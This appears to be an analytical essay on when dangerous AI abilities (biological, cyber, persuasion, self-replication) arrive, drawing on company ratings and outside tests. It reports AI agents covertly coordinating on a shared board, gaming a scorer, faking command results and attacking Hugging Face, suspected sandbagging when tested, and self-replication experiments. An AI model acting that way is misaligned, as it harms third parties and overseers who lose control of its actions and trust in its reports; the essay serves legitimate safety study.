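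Faster progress shortens the gaps between abilities, and there is some evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. If every ability sped up that much, a 12-month gap would last about six months, or between four and eight across METR's range.

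A speed-up confined to some abilities could widen the gaps between abilities. If coding accelerates and judgement does not, for example, the distance between them grows. Even abilities with the same threshold can arrive at different times if they grow at different rates. Three doublings take nine months at the mathematics contest's rate and five years at Tesla's.

### Where the formula fails

Targeted training is the most obvious problem, because it changes the specific part that the formula holds fixed. It can push one skill well ahead of the others, and Morris and colleagues suggest that training on automatically checkable rewards may increase this jaggedness. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was an extreme case, superhuman at Go and incapable of anything else. A company could also close a gap quickly by working on the lagging skill, so an ability that looked two years away might arrive with the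 next model.

Doublings of task length are not all equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A formula that assumes every doubling takes the same amount of time will overestimate some gaps and underestimate others.

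Estimates of how long tasks take humans are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that uncertainty in these estimates changes METR's doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in only one domain would change the measured gap between domains by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month doubling rate, while an error that affected every domain equally would leave the gap unchanged.

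AI may also improve more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own research tasks to argue that the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The data cover one company over a few months. If the same holds for the work that dangerous acts require, the gaps are longer than the table suggests.

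Physical skills fit the formula badly because task length may not measure difficulty at all. METR found this problem with video, where models did almost as well on long clips as on short ones. Laboratory work has a similar problem, since a culture may take three days to grow regardless of the scientist's skill. A longer time horizon also doesn't improve a model's manual dexterity.

The hardest quantity to estimate is the skill level each dangerous ability requires. AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how its results would translate to real systems with active defences. Nobody knows whether sustained self-replication requires the skill to complete week-long tasks or year-long ones. Each doubling of the required task length delays the ability's arrival by the time AI takes to double the length of task it can complete. If that takes four months,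 and one dangerous ability requires tasks two to 32 times as long as another does, it will arrive four to 20 months later. If it might instead require shorter tasks, even the order is unknown.

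## The record from 2023 to 2026: biological and cyber abilities

Nobody knows exactly how much skill a biological or cyber attack takes, but AI companies have had to choose capability thresholds. Their ratings of successive models show when each company believed, or feared, that a model had crossed one. Biological assistance alarmed the companies first, but OpenAI has since given cyber offence the more serious rating.

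### What the thresholds mean

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company dates the first version to December 2023, well before any model came close to the levels that now matter. Anthropic has a similar document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its labels CB-1 and CB-2 refer to chemical and biological weapons. In plain words, the main thresholds are these:

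| Threshold | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | Give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm |
| OpenAI, Critical in biology | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without a person |
| OpenAI, High in cyber | Remove the obstacles that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
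| OpenAI, Critical in cyber | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without a person, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a broad goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts that a team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind |
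| Anthropic, Tier 2 in cyber | Run whole cyber operations alone, invent new means of attack and adapt to keep its access |

The same label can stand for very different amounts of skill. High in biology concerns a beginner with a model's help, whereas Critical in cyber concerns a model working alone against good defences. The dates when models reached these levels therefore show when each company thought stronger safeguards were due, not that a model was better at one subject than at another.

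### Biology crosses first

OpenAI's original framework had four risk levels, from Low to Critical. The company rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats in August 2024. A month later it rated o1-preview Medium, because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI's first Medium rating for cyber came about five months after that, in February 2025, for deep research, a tool for writing long reports.

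In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards, although it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them, as gentic.news notes. Anthropic says the rules for releasing models under ASL-3 mainly concern chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise. To meet those rules, the company built classifiers, separate programs that scan a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material.

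OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code. The company wrote in the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the safety report published with the model, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as High anyway.

Two rival companies had taken much the same step within two months, and neither claimed to have proved the ability existed. Their dates show when they could no longer rule it out. The ability may have arrived later, and only a laboratory trial with novices could test that directly.

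Anthropic's doubts lasted most of a year. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessments, lists Anthropic's April 2026 view of Claude Mythos Preview as "CB-1 threshold likely crossed". By then a model could save even experts substantial time and combine knowledge from different fields. Given its safeguards, Anthropic still put the risk of catastrophe at "very low but not negligible".

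### What a biology score measures

A model may refuse dangerous questions that it could answer correctly, so its score can understate its ability. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released to approved laboratories in October 2026, is the same trained network as GPT-6 Astra with looser limits on what it will answer. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right.

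OpenAI corrects for this by also calculating a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 then scores 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI takes as an indication of High. It passes the equivalent mark on three of four tests. The correction deliberately errs toward overstating the model's ability, which makes sense when the purpose is to avoid missing a danger. OpenAI cautions that the tests cover specific abilities and do not fully measure a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

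Small differences in how a test is set up can also change the score. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI lowered one of GPT-6 Astra's published biology results from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra, unlike the models it was compared with, had been able to search the web during the test.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic has said since spring 2026 that its strongest models probably reach CB-1 but do not reach CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 in September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and in November for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable, which has the stricter safeguards.

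A multiple-choice test cannot show whether a model could replace a rare specialist, so Anthropic relies heavily on exercises with experts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews safety documents in his newsletter thezvi, quotes the results for Mythos 5.2. Each participant used the model on a research problem involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders marked the reports on qualities such as feasibility.

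Participants and graders judged that the model saved a lot of time. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without it, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days. Their estimate for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September, was 8.4 days.

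The plans were much less impressive. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem and treated small variations on existing work as new ideas. Specialists are valuable partly because they know which ideas will fail, and the model was poor at predicting this. But some of these problems came from the software around the model, and better software might fix them.

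Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed its conclusion. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. Both criticisms seem fair, because the quoted results don't show whether saving 30 working days or scoring 5 for feasibility would be enough, and the time saved nearly doubled between two models released within two months of each other.

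Anthropic also updated its policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop such weapons, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

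The difference could decide when CB-2 arrived. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts in the same report that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift (an improvement over what they could do with other tools). That sounds very close to the old definition. If Anthropic had kept that definition, it might have had to say that its models reached CB-2 in mid-2026, little more than a year after it introduced ASL-3.

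In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that the new wording considers only the replacement of experts and ignores other ways a model could help produce a new weapon. For example, a model might let a team that already has experts work ten times faster. However, "significantly help" is vague enough to cover a good search engine, whereas the expert exercises can at least test whether a model replaces a specialist.

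### Little movement in biology by late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has separate groups of tests for High and Critical biological ability. OpenAI kept GPT-6.2 Astra at High. According to thezvi, the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the tests for High and slightly better overall on those for Critical.

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an outside group, similarly describes mixed changes and no distinct jump in ability. On a test of practical virology knowledge, versions of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra, while the expert baseline was 21.6%. The model improved a little on questions about human pathogens but got worse at molecular biology and at highly specialised questions. These figures exclude questions the model refused to answer.

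A written test can measure little further improvement in a model that already beats experts by 40 points, and Critical requires other abilities, such as original research or unsupervised laboratory work. OpenAI has begun to explore both. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, in which the model had to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Another test measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow, using harmless organisms, the model could carry out alone. Sequitur Research, which ran the simulation, found large improvements, contrary to most of the other results. However, two leading experts judged the model weak at thinking up threats.

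Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back, deliberately or not. If he is right, biology lags cyber by less than the test results suggest. OpenAI did find that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. But a model that held back whenever it recognised a test would presumably have done so in the cyber tests too, and its results there were excellent. Mowshowitz's explanation therefore requires the model to have held back mainly in biology, and there is no direct evidence of that.

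### Cyber reaches Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber on 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution. By the summer it rated the GPT-5.6 models High in both biology and cyber. OpenAI said the strongest model could find flaws and build parts of an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), but could not carry out complete attacks alone in its tests.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that, given strong early test results, it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. It released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

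The evidence on cyber abilities was much more direct than the evidence in biology. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that requires models to exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so the company made a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GPT-6 Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

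These results fit the first half of OpenAI's definition, which concerns unknown flaws in protected systems. How many systems count as "many" is a matter of judgement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on a similar set of browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet the security firm Irregular found that no model could break into a fully protected target or solve its 15 hardest challenges, so a model can reach Critical and still fail against the best defences.

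OpenAI also rates GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, as Critical. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, classed as high-severity. The model also helped them write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

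Anthropic has not declared that any of its models crossed an equivalent threshold. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. A Mozilla engineer said it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches of Firefox. Even so, Anthropic says the model falls short of Tier 2.

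The two companies may well agree about the facts, and the wording of their thresholds is a likely reason for their different ratings. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it meets either of two conditions, while Anthropic's Tier 2 requires a single model to have complete autonomy, new means of attack and the ability to adapt and keep its access. Epoch AI's general index, which Mowshowitz cites, supports this explanation by rating Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra about equal, although models with similar overall ability can still differ in hacking skill.

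### The simulated networks

Company ratings are developers' judgements of their own products, so outside tests are a useful check. AISI has estimated doubling times for cyber tasks and has also built simulated company networks in which a model has to complete a long attack where later stages depend on earlier ones.

One of these networks requires 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16. Mythos Preview, which followed within months, completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two Mythos versions could be luck, but the change from completing half the steps on average to sometimes completing all of them is harder to attribute to luck.

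On a test like this, a small improvement in reliability per step can double the number of completed attacks. If every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeds at each step with probability $p$ finishes all 32 steps with probability $p^{32}$. To finish 30% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 96.3% per step. To finish 60% of the time, it needs about 98.4%, which is only two percentage points higher. This is a rough estimate, because real steps differ in difficulty and models can often try again.

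AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network that, unlike its earlier ones, had no deliberately planted route to success. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

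Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. The test therefore shows what they can do once inside a network, but provides little evidence of whether they could get in. AISI describes the simulated network as hardened, but it ran the models without the safeguards on the public versions. A real attacker would have to get around those safeguards and evade or act faster than any security team monitoring the network.

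The set-up error matters less when comparing models. AISI's results changed sharply between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI raised its rating from High to Critical between the same two models.

### The gaps between the dates

OpenAI provides the clearest sequence because it has applied the same two levels to both subjects since 2025.

| From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| High in biology, 17 July 2025 | High in cyber, 5 February 2026 | 203 days, or 6.7 months |
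| High in cyber, 5 February 2026 | Critical in cyber, 1 September 2026 | 208 days, or 6.8 months |
| High in biology, 17 July 2025 | Critical in biology | At least 16 months, as of 17 November 2026 |

OpenAI's models reached High in biology nearly seven months before they did in cyber. They went from High to Critical in cyber in less than seven months, but had still not reached Critical in biology 16 months after reaching High. At AISI's doubling times of eight and 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would have grown about 1.8 to 2.7 times between OpenAI's two cyber ratings. If the ratings are right, a model does not have to improve very much to go from High to Critical in cyber.

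The thresholds themselves could explain the change of order. If modest help is enough to make a novice dangerous, a fairly weak model can reach High in biology. Critical in biology requires expert invention or a fully automated laboratory process, so the gap between High and Critical may be much wider in biology than in cyber.

Cyber ability may also be growing faster than biological ability. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, success on the browser test rose by 22 percentage points, while the virology score rose by about three. The tests are too different for these gains to be really comparable, but the contrast is what one would expect if training works best on tasks whose results a computer can check.

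It may also be harder to recognise when a model crosses a threshold in biology than in cyber. OpenAI could watch GPT-6 Astra break into a browser. But somebody would have to make a dangerous new pathogen to establish that a model can design one, and no responsible laboratory would do that. A company has to infer Critical ability in biology from harmless substitutes, so it may recognise the crossing late, or declare it early out of caution, as OpenAI did with High.

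Google DeepMind saw the opposite order in 2025, with a cyber warning before a biological one. The company sets alerts somewhat below its thresholds, as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cyber alert in the first half of the year, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for biological and related weapons in August. An alert is a weaker finding than a crossed threshold, but the reversed order suggests that biology came first at OpenAI and Anthropic partly because of where those companies set their thresholds and how cautious they were.

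OpenAI now expects to need its Critical safeguards in biology too. In passages from the GPT-6.2 card that thezvi quotes, the company says it has begun preparing to cross that threshold and is developing four scenarios for planning its safeguards, but it gives no date. When it published the card, cyber had reached the Critical level 77 days earlier and biology had not yet reached it.

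## The record from 2023 to 2026: persuasion, self-replication and autonomy

Companies have set levels for biology and cyber and test new models against them, so they can date their ratings in both areas. They have hardly any such ratings for persuasion and self-replication, so the evidence on those comes mostly from experiments. Some of the evidence on autonomy comes from unplanned incidents.

### AI against expert persuaders

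The strongest evidence so far on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), released in June 2026 by a team mainly from Oxford and AISI. The team ran four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the team counted only the change in ratings beyond that group's.

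| Human persuaders | Number | Points of movement | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best of them could win £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it, comparing each group of debaters with the AI in the same experiment, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be chance. The best debater scored 9.9 points, 4.0 fewer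 than the AI.

The AI seems to have won by producing more text. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. So a model can out-argue an expert without any special insight into a person's weaknesses. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

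In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift.

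How much the fading matters depends on the harm. Someone trying to shift a country's politics needs many people to stay persuaded, or at least to vote before the effect wears off. A system that needs a person to mix some chemicals only has to persuade that person once. But giving away a few pence is very different from helping with a crime, and the participants were volunteers whom the researchers paid to keep talking. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI may struggle to reach its targets, and that although it is more persuasive than strangers, it may not be more persuasive than people the listener already trusts.

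### Two companies, two decisions

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside cyber, weapons and model autonomy. It stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, although its recent models had risen to Medium in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the whole revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

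OpenAI first said, in explaining why it dropped persuasion, that it already prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views and builds in safeguards to support the ban. Mowshowitz, who quotes this explanation in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thinks dropping persuasion was a serious mistake. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, suggested in Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

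OpenAI's decision is partly defensible, because a threshold needs a level at which harm becomes severe, and it is hard to say how many points of opinion change on a political question would be severe. However, a usage ban covers only what customers do with the product. It doesn't measure how persuasive a model has become, and it does little about a model that manipulates people for its own purposes.

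By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the threshold as covering models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. The company told Axios that it had developed new tests, some with human participants.

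Google DeepMind (2026) described one such study in March. Participants were randomly assigned to get their information without AI, from a model that was not explicitly instructed to steer them, or from a model that was. The researchers measured how often a model tried to manipulate people and how well its attempts worked, since a model that rarely tries may still be very good at it. The company was still calling its threshold for harmful manipulation "exploratory", but it kept harmful manipulation among its misuse risks when it revised its framework in April 2026 (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

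Google DeepMind's decision looks better in hindsight. Fourteen months after OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI could be more persuasive than champion debaters. They also found that the effect faded, which is a reason to set a high threshold, but a company has to keep measuring persuasion to know whether the effects of its newer models last longer.

### Self-replication, step by step

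To replicate itself, a system has to obtain money or computers, get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), install them on a new machine and keep the copy running. AISI's RepliBench tests these steps separately. In its first round, in 2025, models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread by themselves and extract weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that many suppliers require and to keep a copy running for long.

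A model that fails tests of several steps necessary for self-replication probably can't replicate, but one that passes a test of every step might still fail to put them together. AISI does not claim that passing every test shows a model can replicate.

The success rate on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. AISI calls these tests "simplified self-replication" and thought an attempt was unlikely to work under real conditions. According to techUK, a British trade association, AISI also found no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour alongside the growing skills.

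In 2026 researchers began testing the whole sequence. Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, told models to break into a vulnerable server and copy themselves onto it, along with the software they need to run, for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Claude Opus 4 succeeded 6% of the time, and Opus 4.6, released less than a year later, succeeded 81% of the time. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. In a longer demonstration, a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, spread through four machines on three continents after a single instruction, using a different flaw each time.

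Palisade had planted those flaws. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less impressive results in a company with even moderate monitoring. He adds that a large model would be very easy to notice, because it would have to send about 100 gigabytes through the network for each new copy.

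That objection is weaker for small models. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, examined whether a model could spread through cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. At four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 4.5 gigabytes.

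Models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps of self-replication, but they make mistakes when combining them. The larger open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in Anthropic's simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and think small replicators may be possible soon afterwards.

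Such a replicator would be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days, but there would be no central machine to switch off. If the number doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about a million in 60 days. But if owners and security companies removed copies faster than the model made new ones, the replicator would die out.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, calls the evidence for autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It weighs two studies from 2025, one mildly positive and the other, RepliBench, mildly negative. No model in either study kept replicating without help while acquiring resources and evading detection. The newer tests partly fill that gap by showing models joining the steps together, but they don't show whether a copy could pay for its computers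 or survive while people were hunting for it.

OpenAI does not rate self-replication either. The April 2025 revision made it a research category, which means the company studies it without setting levels. Mowshowitz objects to waiting until someone can describe the path to harm in detail, and he thinks waiting is especially bad for replication. A path nobody had thought of would presumably be the hardest to defend against.

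### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems although nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release and was running with reduced safeguards. The agents had been assigned 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and nearly all the exercises the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

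OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' records over six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the exercises, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had done it. Much of what followed was an attempt to fool this nonexistent check, and some 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

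Some of the agents deliberately risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others, and the group reached milestones that no member could have reached alone. A company that tests models one at a time could therefore correctly conclude that a single agent falls short of a threshold and still be surprised by what a thousand of them do together.

The attack also shows how long such activity can go unnoticed. The agents set up the message board on 8 July, but OpenAI found them only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. One OpenAI team had seen similar behaviour in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July did not know what it meant.

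The incident is much weaker evidence about self-replication. OpenAI had started all of the agents and supplied the computers they ran on, and activity on the board dropped as their runs ended. There is also little sign that the agents pursued power or survival for its own sake. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they put a lot of work into disguising their cheating from the scoring program.

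The investigation focused almost entirely on 7 to 13 July, although the break-in to OpenAI's own systems went on for several more days. The three researchers also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

A smaller incident suggests that the problem was not limited to OpenAI. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs (8%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often the public versions would do this. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident about an hour after discovering what had happened.

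### Five abilities on one timeline

The table combines these decisions with the companies' ratings for biology and cyber. It also includes the levels for stealth and for machine-learning research in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons assistance | High, 17 July 2025 | Stricter safeguards, May 2025; CB-1 "likely crossed", April 2026 | Early-warning alert, August 2025 |
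| Cyber offence | High, 5 February 2026; Critical, 1 September 2026 | Short of Tier 2, November 2026 | Early-warning alert, first half of 2025 |
| Persuasion | Medium by April 2025, then unrated | No category, April 2025 | Threshold added, 22 September 2025 |
| Self-replication and autonomy | Research category for replication, April 2025 | Forecast of small replicators within months, 12 October 2026 | Level for stealth and situational awareness, in the April 2026 framework |
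| Research automation | Category for AI self-improvement, April 2025 | Threshold added, October 2024 | Levels for machine-learning research, in the April 2026 framework |

Only the first two rows are much help in dating when an ability arrived, because most of the dates in the other three are when a company changed its rules.

Even the first two rows are less reliable than they look, because several of the ratings were precautions. Anthropic said that a model had probably crossed the threshold about 11 months after its own precautionary rating. If OpenAI was equally early, its models reached High in biology around June 2026, four months after its cyber rating. OpenAI may have been early with the cyber rating too, so it is uncertain which High level its models reached first.

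Changes to the rules can also hide the fact that a model has crossed a threshold. No rating would show any gains in persuasion by OpenAI's models since April 2025. Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for new biological weapons may also have hidden a crossing.

Test results can make an ability seem to arrive later or earlier than it did. A model that recognises a test may hold back, as Mowshowitz suspects GPT-6.2 Astra did in biology, which would make the ability seem to arrive late. The July agents instead tried to pass exercises they could not solve. Wijk and colleagues found faked command results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The fakes were small, but a company that missed successful cheating of this kind could date an ability too early.

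The companies also set different thresholds, which may help explain why biology was the first area to reach the threshold at OpenAI and cyber was the first at Google DeepMind. Release schedules also matter because companies usually publish ratings when they release a model, and the model behind most of the July attack was never meant for release.

By July 2026, AI agents had broken into a real company's systems, but nobody has yet shown a model sustaining itself and its copies outside a test. This ordering does not depend on anyone's rating. It is also what one would expect if a replicator has to break into machines before it can spread through them. A system could rent computers instead, but then it would have to earn money and pass identity checks. The ordering is uncertain mainly because a successful replicator would probably hide, so the absence of sightings is weaker evidence than a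 failed test.

The AI systems beat the debaters in late 2025, so persuasion in short text conversations also came before sustained replication. The order of persuasion and cyber offence depends on the threshold chosen for each, as does the order of biology and cyber offence.

The gap between hacking and replication may be short. If Zhou and Freeman are right about small models, a replicator could be possible within about six months of the Hugging Face attack, though it would be far weaker than the systems that carried it out.

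## When a catastrophe needs several abilities at once

A catastrophe that requires both hacking and sustained self-replication cannot happen until AI can sustain self-replication, however good it gets at hacking. This is the simplest form of the gating argument, with self-replication as the gating capability.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous abilities. The team, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, lists nine, including deception, political strategy, long-term planning, hacking and self-replication. Harm on the scale that concerns them, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, is hard to cause. Even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail at it, as did Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists.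 Morris and colleagues likewise think that planning a biological attack would take reasoning and coding as well as knowledge of biology. Shevlane and colleagues leave it to later research to find out which combinations would be the most dangerous.

### Product, minimum and sum

Economists have already worked out the mathematics of processes that one weak part can ruin. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, begins with the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the cold made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. He describes a firm whose product depends on many tasks, where a mistake in any one of them can make the product worthless. Leaving out the parts of his formula that deal with capital and the size of the firm, the chance that everything works is

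$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n$$

where $q_i$ is the chance of doing task $i$ properly. If an attack takes five steps, four of which succeed 99% of the time and one 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 9.6% of the time ($0.99^4 \times 0.10$).

Abilities can also combine in other ways. Charles Jones (2007), in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Taken literally, this means the result equals the lowest score. Garett Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, contrasts Kremer's kind of job with "foolproof" jobs, where two mediocre workers are as good as one excellent one. If dangerous abilities worked like that, they would add up, and a strong one could make up for a weak one. The table compares the three rules, with the sum divided by five to keep it on the same scale.

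| Rule | Four at 99%, one at 10% | Strong four raised to 100% | Weak one raised to 50% | All five at 63% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 9.6% | 10% | 48% | 9.9% |
| Minimum | 10% | 10% | 50% | 63% |
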